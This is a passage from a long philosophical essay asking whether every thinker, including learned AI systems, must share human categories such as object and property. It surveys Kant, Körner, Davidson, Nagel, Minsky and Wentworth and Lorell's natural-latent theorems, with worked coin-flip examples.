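5. The categories stand or fall together, so a thinker with the concept of cause has them all.

It follows that every finite rational thinker has our categories. Kant seems to rule out the objection that our awareness of the moral law shows only that humans are subject to it, since he insisted that freedom must belong to all rational beings and that no experience of human nature could prove it. Another objection, that a thinker might be free without thinking of itself as free, fits badly with his claim that to be conscious of the moral law is to be conscious of one's freedom. Gomes and Stephenson conclude that, unless someone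 can justify limiting the argument in some such way, there is a strong case that Kant was committed to Necessity on practical grounds.

The argument concerns what Kant should have said, and it will persuade only people who accept his ethics. Even they may doubt that it applies to learned systems. An agent that maximises paperclips plans ahead and represents causes, but the argument does not apply to it if the moral law does not bind it. The argument also depends heavily on its last premise, and it is hard to see why a robot that represents what its movements cause must also represent lasting substances.

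### Körner's three methods

The philosopher Stephan Körner argued in the 1960s that it is impossible to prove that a set of categories is the only one, whatever Kant may have intended. Crelier's *Rearguing Transcendentally* reconstructs his argument and the debate that followed. For Körner, a scheme divides experience into objects using two kinds of attribute. *Constitutive* attributes belong to everything that counts as an object, and *individuating* attributes distinguish one object from another. In Kant's scheme, being a substance is constitutive, and position in time and Euclidean space is individuating. A vase counts as an object because it lasts through changes, and it is distinct from an identical vase because the two are in different places.

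Körner agreed that a philosopher can find out which scheme people use, but held that the philosopher must then prove that every possible way of dividing experience belongs to that scheme. He thought Kant had neglected this proof because Kant took the mathematics and physics of his day to be beyond doubt. Physicists have since given up Newton's account of space and time, and with it the assumption that space must be Euclidean. Körner could find only three ways to attempt the proof.

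- *Compare the scheme with experience that nobody has yet sorted.* Any description of experience already sorts it. To report a blue patch to the left of a brown one is to have divided the scene into patches with colours and positions. And even if the scheme did fit unsorted experience, another might fit it too.
- *Compare the scheme with its rivals.* Anyone who has a genuine rival to compare has already conceded that the scheme is not unique.
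- *Examine the scheme from within.* This can show how the scheme works, but not that nothing else would.

In *Are transcendental deductions impossible?*, Eva Schaper (1974) defended the view that we discover the pattern common to all conceptual schemes by examining our own. She remarked that if Körner was right, nobody need bother any longer with the details of Kant's argument, but she thought this optimism misplaced. In her view, Körner was inconsistent, because he held that nobody can think outside the scheme they use, yet asked about alternatives as if he could survey them from outside. She argued that any alternative we can even consider must meet the conditions for being an intelligible scheme, much as a translation must share some general principles of meaning with the original. She concluded that a supposed alternative is either a variation on the common pattern or not intelligible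 at all.

In *Transcendental Arguments and Conceptual Schemes*, which reconsiders Körner's argument, Jeff Malpas (1990) objected that Schaper's argument is circular. Crelier reports that his main question is where Schaper gets her test for a genuine scheme. If she takes it from our own scheme, she assumes that ours sets the standard for all the others, which is what she had to prove. If she takes it from another scheme, she admits that another scheme exists. She might say that the test consists of general principles behind every scheme, but then someone can ask whether those principles are the only possible ones, which raises the same problem again.

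Suppose we count something as a conceptual scheme only if it lets a thinker recognise a thing as the same one it met before. A robot that only keeps patterns of colour and pressure within bounds would then lack a conceptual scheme, but this follows from how we chose to define the term.

Malpas thought that attempts to prove our conceptual scheme is not unique also fail. To prove this, someone has to present an alternative that we can understand. But once we understand it, we have brought it within our own way of thinking, and it no longer seems to be a true alternative. So no one can prove that the scheme is unique, or that it isn't, without already assuming the conclusion.

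Mathematicians can prove that something is unique, given certain conditions. For example, if an agent's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, its utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The theorem does not show that every agent must meet those conditions. A proof that only one set of categories is possible would likewise have to start from conditions on what counts as a thinker, and anyone who doubted the conclusion could doubt those conditions.

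The philosopher Richard Rorty proposed the more limited aim of showing that a particular rival scheme depends on ours without appearing to. Quine's language without variables may be an example, if we can understand E(V ∩ B) only as being about an object that is both a vase and broken. A philosopher could rule out rivals this way as they turned up, but could never rule out all of them, since most possible rivals will not have occurred to anyone.

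### What we must believe about other minds

Kant, Strawson and Schaper all give *transcendental arguments*. They argue that something must be the case because thought or experience would be impossible otherwise. Barry Stroud's objection to Strawson, that we can re-identify a vase by the usual criteria even if a guest has swapped it for a copy, applies to a great many arguments of this type. When someone argues that we could not think as we do unless some claim *p* were true, Stroud replies that it always seems enough for us to *believe* p. To get from our believing p to p being true, we would need a further principle, for example that a belief makes sense only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who had that principle could use it directly against the sceptic, without the transcendental argument.

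This objection does little to weaken the claim that thinkers must believe in lasting objects, because that claim is itself about belief. It is a more serious problem for a claim of uniqueness, such as "no thinker could lack the category of object". At best, a transcendental argument would show that *we* must believe this of other thinkers, and the belief might still be false. We might have to believe it because we cannot make sense of a mind without ascribing thoughts about objects to it.

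Kant wrote that we can represent other thinkers only by transferring our own consciousness to them. The Kant scholar Stephen Engstrom infers that we cannot represent thinkers with different categories, and that there could be none. Gomes and colleagues reply that being unable to represent something usually leaves open whether it is possible. The inference would be safe only if the description of such a thinker contradicted itself, as "married bachelor" does. Gomes and colleagues do not say whether Engstrom has shown this.

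Some philosophers have responded to Stroud by giving transcendental arguments a more modest role, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* describes. The arguments might show, for instance, how our beliefs are connected without proving that they are true. A modest argument could show that people who give up the category of object must also give up counting and re-identifying things, but that result would be about only one scheme.

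### Rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbithood

Perhaps we could avoid these difficulties by asking other thinkers what they are talking about. Quine's linguist tries this after hearing the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. To find out whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", the linguist might point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, the word seems not to mean "undetached rabbit part", because an ear and a foot are different parts.

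But the linguist had to ask the question in the speaker's language, and so had to decide which word means "same". If that word really means "belongs to the same animal as", someone talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. The linguist can keep either account of "gavagai" by adjusting the translations of other words to fit. Quine concluded that nothing in a speaker's behaviour determines what the words refer to. Philosophers call this thesis the *indeterminacy of reference*.

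Quine also gave an example from a real language, Japanese. To mention five oxen, a speaker uses a numeral, a classifier for animals and the word for "ox". We can take the classifier with the numeral, as a way of counting animals, and say that the noun applies to individual oxen. Or we can take the classifier with the noun and say that the noun refers to cattle in bulk, which the classifier divides into "head of cattle". Either way, the phrase means "five oxen", and the speaker uses it in the same circumstances.

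A more general version of the argument uses a little mathematics. Let *f* be a rule that pairs each thing with a different thing, never pairing two things with the same one. It might pair each thing with all the rest of the universe. We now reinterpret the whole language, so that a name that stood for *a* stands for f(a), and each predicate F gives way to a predicate F\* that is true of f(x) exactly when F is true of x. Then

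F\*(f(a)) is true if and only if F(a) is true.

On the new interpretation, "The vase is broken" is about everything except the vase, but it and every other sentence are true in the same circumstances as before. No list of the sentences a speaker accepts could therefore show which interpretation is right.

This version is more sweeping but matters less for comparing categories. It changes *which* objects the speaker refers to, but on both interpretations the speaker refers to objects and ascribes properties to them. The rabbit example matters more because "gavagai" could also mean that rabbithood is present here, as "It is raining" reports rain. A speaker who meant that would be reporting a feature of the place without picking out an object. If Quine is right, linguists could translate every known language into sentences about objects without having shown that all speakers of those languages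 think in terms of objects.

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that some translations explain a speaker's behaviour better than others. Suppose a brown rabbit with one white foot runs by. If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, speakers should agree that there is a white gavagai, since the foot is one. If they deny this, the linguist could reinterpret "white" as "part of a white animal", but would then have to explain how speakers apply the same word to huts and clouds. It is much simpler to suppose that they mean whole rabbits.

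Evans's point makes the odd translations look contrived, and most people would favor "rabbit". But we judge an explanation simple by the concepts we already have, so his point will reassure only people who already believe that every thinker uses the category of object. Engineers can look inside a learned system, but they too can find several interpretations that fit the same network.

### Davidson on failures of translation

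Davidson learned much of his method from Quine, but he came to reject the division between a conceptual scheme and the experience or world it organises. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, he counted two schemes as different only if translation between their languages fails, and he considered total failure first.

To say that an untranslatable language expresses a conceptual scheme, we need some reason to call it a language. The reason philosophers usually give is that it organises or fits experience. Davidson objected that one can organise only something that has parts. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but would be baffled by an order to leave these alone and organise the closet itself. If speakers of the language organise a world of many things, and we can say which things, we already have a basis for translating what they say about them.

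"Fitting" does no better. For a set of sentences to fit all possible experience is just for the sentences to be true. A different scheme would therefore be a set of sentences that are mostly true but that we cannot translate. Davidson doubted that we understand truth apart from translation. According to the logician Alfred Tarski, a satisfactory definition of truth for a language must imply, for each of its sentences, a statement such as

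"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence into the language in which we give the definition. If we had no translation, we would have nothing to write there.

Davidson argued that partial failure gives us no clear case in which we would have to say that concepts differ, though it seems easier to imagine, since two languages might match in most areas and diverge in one. On his account of interpretation, an interpreter must assume that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true in order to find out what the speaker means. He imagined a companion who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. (Both are two-masted boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) The companion may have misjudged the position of the mast, or may use "yawl" for what we call a ketch. If the companion can see the boat clearly, we naturally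 choose the second explanation. We can attribute a disagreement to different beliefs or to different concepts, and Davidson thought that in general no evidence forces the choice.

Davidson concluded that if it makes no sense to call conceptual schemes different, "neither can we intelligibly say that they are one". He therefore did not infer that everyone shares a single scheme. Calling a scheme the only one contrasts it with others that might have existed, and his argument removes that contrast. If Davidson is right, his essay does not support the strict claim that all thinkers must share human categories, because neither that claim nor its denial has a definite meaning.

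Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes applies only to schemes in a strong sense, meaning entire ways of thinking that nobody could translate into ours. If a scheme is just a stock of concepts, then people's schemes obviously differ, because one person has the concept "laptop" and another does not. Davidson accepted differences that people can explain to one another.

One objection is that people can understand a language without translating it, as children do with their first language. An adult might likewise learn an alien language by living among its speakers, and then find that much of it had no English equivalent. That would be good evidence that a language can be meaningful but, for the time being, untranslatable into English. Davidson could answer that English would soon borrow the missing words, as it has borrowed many others. This is plausible for a missing noun, but less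 so for a language whose sentences combine words in an unfamiliar way, because borrowing a word does not import the grammar that gives it its use.

Crelier also objects that Davidson's own argument is transcendental, in that it sets out what must hold for interpretation to be possible. Stroud's objection then applies to it as well. Interpreters may have to assume that a stranger mostly agrees with them, but it does not follow that the stranger does.

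### Nagel's nine-year-olds

The philosopher Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson's argument makes reality depend on what we can think. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They can talk and know a good deal, but they cannot understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal proof. One of them wonders whether the world has features that none of them will ever grasp. Another, who reasons as Davidson does, answers that this suggestion makes no sense because they could never translate what anyone said about such features.

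The nine-year-old who said that reality might have features they could never conceive was right, since we can conceive some of those features. Nagel pointed out that other beings might likewise understand things that we can't. If the nine-year-old's claim made sense, so does our claim that reality may exceed anything we could conceive.

Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds is persuasive against the view that a thought must be translatable into our language to count as a thought. It gives less support to the idea that the basic categories could be different. The nine-year-olds lack advanced concepts that no lesson could teach them, but they share our categories of object, property and temporal order, and probably value too. The concepts they lack are more like "laptop" than like "object". The example gives us a reason to admit that our concepts may be incomplete, but it doesn't settle whether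 a thinker could replace the most general of them. That possibility is harder to illustrate, because any illustration has to be one that we understand.

In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, Colin McGinn turns this last point into a dilemma. He argues that to have a concept of someone's concept of red, a person must have the concept of red. So if we can think about the concepts in an alien scheme, we share them, and the scheme is not alien. If we do not share them, we can only point at the alien and say "whatever scheme that creature has", without any idea of what we mean. McGinn accepts that such schemes may exist but denies that we can form a conception of them. He adds that even the word "conceptual" may not suit what goes on in an alien's head.

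It seems possible to know more about a concept than its name without sharing it. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, while humans typically have three, and biologists can work out which lights a bird will tell apart that look identical to us. They know how the bird's colours relate to one another and to wavelengths, though they cannot see them. We might know an alien category in a similar way, by how it relates to other categories and affects behaviour. This knowledge would be incomplete, and we would state it in our own terms.

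### Alien content in machines

Davidson, Nagel and McGinn wrote about imaginary strangers, but Cappelen and Dever argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could be real ones. In one of their examples, people in a community have begun to die younger, and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, crime statistics and traffic data, and singles out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. These may have something in common that no human word or phrase describes.

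In that case we would at least know that the missing expression was a predicate. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a system that makes maps and can redesign its methods. Over time its maps might blend spatial, temporal and political relations and stop using anything like names and predicates, until nobody could recognise them as maps. Familiar grammar would not guarantee familiar meanings either. When a language model produces the sentence "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the sentence, as the model uses it, means that Lucie is high risk.

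Davidson's interpreter might fail with a learned system for two reasons. The interpreter might see that the system sorts things intelligently but have no categories that sort them the same way. Or the system might have no beliefs or desires, which would leave the interpreter with nothing to start from. Davidson could reply that a system without beliefs has no thoughts to translate. That would protect his argument, but his claim about all thinkers would then not apply to the system, however capable it was.

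If we allow alien meanings, we need some way to avoid attributing them to everything. Cappelen and Dever consider someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because in rocks the position of quartz crystals determines what is said. To exclude such cases, they ask what contents are *for*. If a system's job is to guide an economy, we may credit its states with whatever contents best explain how well or badly it does that job. The rock has no job that contents about snow would help to explain. This test is reasonable, but like Schaper's test for a genuine scheme, it comes from us. Cappelen and Dever accept that they have to generalise from the role contents play in human life.

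They are more hopeful than McGinn about dealing with alien contents. Some philosophers hold that "ouch" expresses pain without describing it, so no descriptive sentence translates it. A listener can still pair it with "I am in pain" and respond sensibly. Similar pairings might connect a machine's outputs to human sentences that play a corresponding role. We could also try to adopt the machine's terms. We could easily stipulate that "gloobish" applies to whatever the system detects when its red light flashes, much as Richardson lets F refer to whatever the angels call "flurg". But this gives us a label, not the system's concept. To acquire the concept, we would have to use the word in whatever way gives it its meaning for the system, and we might be unable to do that.

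Shane Denson and M. Beatrice Fazi debated in 2025 whether existing language models are strangers of this sort. Fazi had argued in 2024 that a language model combines its representations into a unified whole, and so builds *a* world of its own without referring to *the* world. For instance, a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it ties neither word to a memory of a summer by the Mediterranean.

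Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against this separate world. When a model invents a book that nobody wrote, we can call it an error only because we take most of the model's sentences to be about the same things as ours. If its language belonged to another world, we would have no reason to regard it as language, let alone as mistaken. Denson does not claim that the model believes what it writes. He thinks the calculations inside it are not in any language, so the question of translating them does not arise.

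Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that the error exists only for the human reader, since the model continued the text in a probable way, as it always does. People and models exchange *tokens*, the units of text that a model processes, but not necessarily meanings, and Fazi sees no shared ontology behind the exchange. She distinguishes the machine's world, the human world and a third that people and machines may build between them. She denies that this makes truth relative, because ways of thinking that lack a common measure can still, with effort, be compared.

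Denson shows what readers must assume to treat a model's output as language. Stroud's objection applies here too, because readers might have to assume a common world and still be wrong about what happens inside the model. But Fazi also needs evidence, because training a model to predict text does not settle whether its internal states stand for seas and books or only for words. Her claim that errors exist only for the reader has also become less convincing now that developers reward models for writing programs that run. Under that training, a program that crashes counts against the model whether or not anyone reads it.

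### What a survey of minds could establish

Since no proof seems to be available, one might hope to settle the matter by counting. Researchers could examine many learners, including people, animals and networks, and see whether all of them have the category of object. Suppose they choose n learners at random from some population and find the category in every one. If a proportion q of the population lacked it, the chance of this result would be

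(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a fraction q of learners lack a category, the chance that n randomly chosen learners all have it is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 3/n. If 300 randomly chosen learners all had the category, researchers could therefore be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one learner in a hundred lacked it.

Finding the same categories in 300 learners would be a strong result about the population sampled. But nobody can draw a random sample of possible thinkers, because only actual ones are available. Actual thinkers are also not independent of one another. Humans inherit similar brains, and language models learn from human writing, so 300 agreeing cases may amount to only a few independent ones. Even if every learner in the universe had a certain category, a thinker without it might still be possible. Kant made a similar point about freedom when he wrote that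 experience of human nature could not show what holds of every rational being.

A survey also has to decide which systems count as thinkers. If researchers count a system only when they can interpret it as thinking about objects, they will find that all thinkers think about objects. They would get this result whatever the other systems were like, so it is no evidence that thinkers must think about objects. The physicist Arthur Eddington described a similar mistake by imagining a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long.

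Researchers make further assumptions when they compare the learners they have included. Bovens (1989) identifies such assumptions in *Can There Be More Than One Set of Categories?*, which criticizes the philosopher Jay Rosenberg. Rosenberg claimed that physics has used several basic sets of concepts, one for Newton's bodies, one for molecules and one for quanta. He thought scientists should adopt a new set when it unites more of their experience than the old one. Bovens replies that we must identify an object in both theories to say that they represent it differently, and we seem to do this by its place in space and time. We must also apply some of the same logic to both sets to judge that one unites more experience without contradiction. Rosenberg therefore has to hold constant some of what he says has changed.

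Researchers use the categories of object, property and temporal order to set up their tests, whatever categories the infant or network turns out to have. Psychologists testing infants, for example, describe a display as a rod behind a block, count it as the same display for each infant, and treat a long look as a response to it. An engineer testing a network with photographs has to decide which of them show the same vase.

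Researchers who assume a category will not necessarily find it in what they study. Eight-month-olds kept track of solid objects but not of poured sand, although the experimenters described both in the same adult terms. To avoid Eddington's mistake, researchers can choose systems by what they achieve, such as crossing a cluttered room or winning at Go, and only then test whether they represent objects. The test could show that they do not, and a single clear case of a capable system without the category would count heavily against the idea that intelligent behaviour requires it. A defender of the strict claim could reply that the system was not really thinking, but would then have to explain what thinking adds to everything the system can do.

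If a survey finds that a system lacks the category of object, researchers still learn little about what the system has instead. They would describe it in phrases like "patterns of pressure that it keeps within bounds", which also refer to things and their properties. So a survey is better for finding where our categories are missing than for finding what other categories there are.

If the survey finds that learners share the same categories, whether other learners would share them too depends on why the surveyed ones agree. A network trained only on gas sensors probably would if the surveyed networks agree because those categories help them predict efficiently, but it might not if they agree because they were trained on photographs taken by people.

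## Why different learners might arrive at the same categories

Even very different learners have finite memory and time, and each takes in only a small part of what goes on around it. If these limits favour some ways of dividing up the world over others, different learners might arrive at the same categories even though thought is possible without those categories. This is "must" in the milder sense, so an argument for it doesn't have to prove that no other categories are possible. The claim could apply to a network that had learned only from gas sensors.

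### Minsky on scarce space and time

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) thought people could talk with extraterrestrials, if both sides wanted to, because both would think in similar ways. His first argument, which he called economics, is that every problem-solver has to manage limited space, time and materials. A problem-solver needs the notion of a thing to manage space and what fills it, the notion of a goal to decide how to use its time, and the notion of a cause to work out what its actions will change.

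Different learners might all divide the world into things because memories of whole scenes would rarely be useful again. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are 2⁵⁰ possible scenes, about a million billion. A robot that stored scenes whole would hardly ever meet the same one twice, so it could rarely apply what it had learned. But if the features fall into five groups of ten that vary independently, such as one group for each object, the robot has only 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 patterns to learn. It can then use what it knows about a vase even after someone has moved the lamp beside it. Minsky considered the objection that aliens might perceive each scene as a whole. He replied that such a memory would match two scenes only if they were almost identical, and would make it hard to pick out relations between their parts.

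Minsky's argument is a good one for the claim that a learner must divide its input into recurring parts, but those parts need not be objects. By "objects" Minsky meant the predictable elements of a description, and warmth or glare can be predictable too. A robot with a feature-placing scheme could store "vasing in the hall" separately from "lamping in the study" and save just as much memory, without ever having to determine whether tonight's vase is the one it saw this morning. The argument therefore supports something closer to the category of property than to that of object.

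Minsky's accounts of causes and goals bear on the other two categories. He held that calling x a cause of y means that x helps predict which actions lead to y. When many small influences combine, a learner cannot track them all, so it has to find parts of the situation within which an action's effects stay mostly local. It can then plan by imagining chains of actions, which it has to represent in order. To explain goals, Minsky pointed to the General Problem Solver, a theory that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s. In this theory, a system solves a hard problem by choosing actions that make progress towards a goal and leave only easier problems. Minsky saw no way to prove that every intelligent problem-solver works like this, but he knew of no other idea as powerful. A system that measures progress has to rank some states above others, so it has a preference ordering,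 though it may have no concept of good.

### Why simple searches find the same ideas

Minsky's second argument, sparseness, is that very simple ideas have few close alternatives, and those are far more complicated. Learners that try simple ideas first will therefore keep finding the same ones.

Minsky's evidence came from Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the first few thousand of them. Some machines stopped, many erased their data, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols one longer, again and again, which is in effect counting. Minsky inferred that machines that do something close to counting, but not quite the same, turn up only much later in such a search, so a mind would almost certainly find ordinary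 counting first.

Arithmetic is also hard to change in small ways. If someone leaves out the number 4 and declares that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and once the rest of arithmetic works again, only the names of the numbers have changed. If someone treats 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0, and adding 4 sheep to 5 gives 3. As a boy, Minsky tried to invent an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and he wrongly concluded that none exists. The three signs can stand for directions 120 degrees apart, which gives the system of complex numbers. Mathematicians had already reached that system by another route, so his mistake rather supports his argument.

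The survey of machines is still weak evidence. One standard format allows 64 machines with a single internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three, so a few thousand is a tiny sample even of the small ones. The format may also favor counting, since a Turing machine already has separate squares with a symbol on each and works one step at a time, which may be why it easily learns to count squares. A theorem about program length offers some reassurance about the format. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest program for a task by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But for the simplest ideas, the ones Minsky cared about, the translator may be much longer than the programs.

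Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He worked out only the case of arithmetic, and suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are isolated in the same way. He thought the reasoning might apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival and control of their surroundings. He expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which have many variants. He also didn't trust people to know which of their ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy but depends on elaborate machinery in the brain.

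### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Minsky thought minds agree mainly because of how they search, while the *natural abstraction hypothesis* attributes the agreement to the world they search in. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the hypothesis as three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021).

1. *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, whatever matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description.
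2. *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. *Convergence*: a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Chaos is one reason to expect that a few quantities can summarize a complicated system. Imagine 100 balls that bounce around in a closed box without losing energy. An exact description takes 600 numbers, three for the position of each ball and three for its velocity. But collisions magnify any uncertainty about the balls, and if each collision doubles it, ten collisions multiply it by about a thousand. Before long, the original positions and velocities are useless for prediction, except as information about quantities that never change, namely the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. Any learner predicting how hard the balls will press on the walls next week has to rely on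 those three. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

Wentworth presented the hypothesis as empirical. He hoped to build a "thermometer for abstractions", a program that would find the natural abstractions in any environment, so that researchers could compare its output with human concepts. In a 2023 exchange, *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, critics doubted that the project was much closer to a major empirical test than two years earlier. Wentworth answered that he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all were easy to convey. The clearest results so far are mathematical.

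### Natural latents and a biased coin

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one learner can be sure that its latent variable has a counterpart in another learner whose concepts it has never seen.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two separate parts of what both learners observe, and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* requires Λ to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once a learner knows Λ, neither part helps to predict the other:

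P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

*Redundancy* requires that a learner can work out Λ from either part alone, by some rules f₁ and f₂:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives an example that meets both conditions exactly. Alice draws random green and purple lines, makes a copy without the purple ones and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent of the two finished pictures. Anyone can identify them from either picture, and once we know them, Alice's purple lines don't help us predict Bob's.

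Most real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after a learner has seen X₁, and it is zero if X₁ determines Λ.

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is either 0.3 or 0.7, with each equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times. X₁ is the record of the first 500 flips and X₂ is the record of the rest. The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because once we know it, the earlier flips don't help us predict the later ones. It also very nearly meets the redundancy condition. In 500 flips, the number of heads is usually within about 20 of 150 if the bias is 0.3, or of 350 if it is 0.7. We can therefore work out the bias from either half by checking whether it contains more than 250 heads.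 The remaining uncertainty is less than a billionth of a billionth of a bit.

The result of the first flip fails both conditions. We can read it off the first half, but the second half reveals only the bias. If the bias is 0.7, the first flip was heads with probability 0.7, which leaves

−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

of uncertainty. Nor does the first flip account for what the two halves have in common. Even if we know that it was heads, finding 340 heads in the first half makes us expect about 350 in the second. This shortfall is also about 0.88 bits, because the first flip leaves that much uncertainty about the bias, and either half would remove it.

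### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners, again Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latent variables. Each learner's variable must satisfy mediation, meaning it fully explains how X₁ and X₂ are connected. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

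The reason is short. Suppose Alice's variable is natural.

1. Fix any value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent.
2. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), which Alice computes from them, are independent too.
3. But those two quantities are always equal, since each is the value of Alice's variable.
4. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither of them varies. So for each value of Bob's variable, Alice's has just one value.

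The converse holds because Bob can choose his latent variable. He could use all of X₁, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing in it to predict, or he could equally use X₂. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, as redundancy requires.

In the coin example, Bob might keep track of the bias together with the first flip, or store all of the first 500 results. Either is enough to compute Alice's variable, the bias, with a negligible chance of error. Bob's variable may not be computable from Alice's, because the bias doesn't determine how the first flip came out. If both learners use natural latents, each variable can be computed from the other, so they carry the same information.

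This partly answers Quine, who thought that the same behaviour is always compatible with quite different meanings. Alice and Bob may picture the world differently, but any picture that explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ must contain the natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell add that the learners still have to find out which words refer to which latents.

A harder problem is that the theorem treats two variables as the same if each can be computed from the other. "A rabbit is here" and "rabbithood is present here" are true on exactly the same occasions, so no natural latent could distinguish them. The theorem supports the claim that learners can translate one another's concepts, but it does not show that the learners have the same internal structure or that both think in terms of objects.

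### How much error the theorem allows

If Bob's variable falls short of mediation by ε_med bits, and Alice's falls short of redundancy by ε_red bits, then someone who knows Bob's is left with only limited uncertainty about Alice's:

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000, and Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the bias is close to one half, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. Someone who knows the bias therefore has no more than about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

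The theorem would be of little use without this tolerance, because exact natural latents are rare. Suppose two cameras each report whether a vase is on the table. It is there half the time, and the reports disagree at random one time in a hundred. The only variable that can be determined with certainty from either report alone is a constant, which carries no information, but a variable that fully explains their agreement must carry about 0.99 bits. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), drawing on an earlier essay, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), explains that an exact natural latent exists only where these two amounts are equal, and that one per cent of noise is enough to make them differ. An approximate natural latent is easy to find. The first camera's report satisfies mediation exactly, and the second camera's report leaves only 0.08 bits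 of uncertainty about it.

The theorem is much less robust to differences between the learners' predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes two learners, Alice and Bob, and a channel carrying a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output equals the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The message is very nearly a perfect natural latent for Alice, but Bob sees nothing for a latent to explain. Their latents therefore differ by a million bits, even though about 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of the other's view. One reader replied that Alice and Bob live in very different worlds, and that a person and a language model probably don't differ in this way. That may be right, but it would limit the guarantee to subjects on which the two learners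 already make nearly the same predictions.

How often the world contains natural latents is still an open question. Wentworth and Lorell state that some sets of observations have none, and their examples of natural latents, such as the temperature of a gas, are cases where many parts carry information about the same quantity.

The other question is whether learners use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell give reasons to expect that they do, but no proof. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a learner with limited capacity for information has a reason to keep it. The coin's bias takes one bit and the record of the first half takes 500 bits, yet they predict the second half about equally well. A natural latent is also the largest variable that every part reveals, so it suits a learner that cannot rely on any single input.

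Wentworth and Lorell cite how quickly children learn words as evidence that people converge in practice. If each example ruled out half of the possible meanings, five examples could identify the right one among at most 32. Children must therefore have excluded nearly all the possibilities before they hear a word. But children inherit much the same brain as the adults who teach them, so similarities between trained networks are more relevant evidence, however one measures them.

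### Vases and redness as natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell describe a case that gives some support to the category of object. In it, a system scrambles most of its state over time but preserves one part, which is approximately a natural latent between the earlier state and the later one. The shape of a vase fits this description. A robot can work out the shape from this morning's image or from tonight's, and once it knows the shape, this morning's shadows don't help it predict tonight's. A learner therefore has a reason to represent something that lasts while other things change.

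It does not follow that the learner represents numerical sameness. Redundancy requires the latent to be computable from each image, and tonight's image would look the same if a guest had swapped the vase for a perfect copy. So no natural latent of the two images could indicate whether they show the same vase. If two cameras had each recorded the whole evening, a natural latent of the recordings could include this information, because both would show the swap.

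Properties raise a similar difficulty. So far, the theory accounts better for the colour of one thing than for a property, such as redness, that many things are supposed to share. The colour of a bicycle is approximately a natural latent of small patches in a photograph of it, since any one patch reveals the colour. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) begins by asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. It proves a theorem inspired by this question but does not explain how the theorem would answer it.

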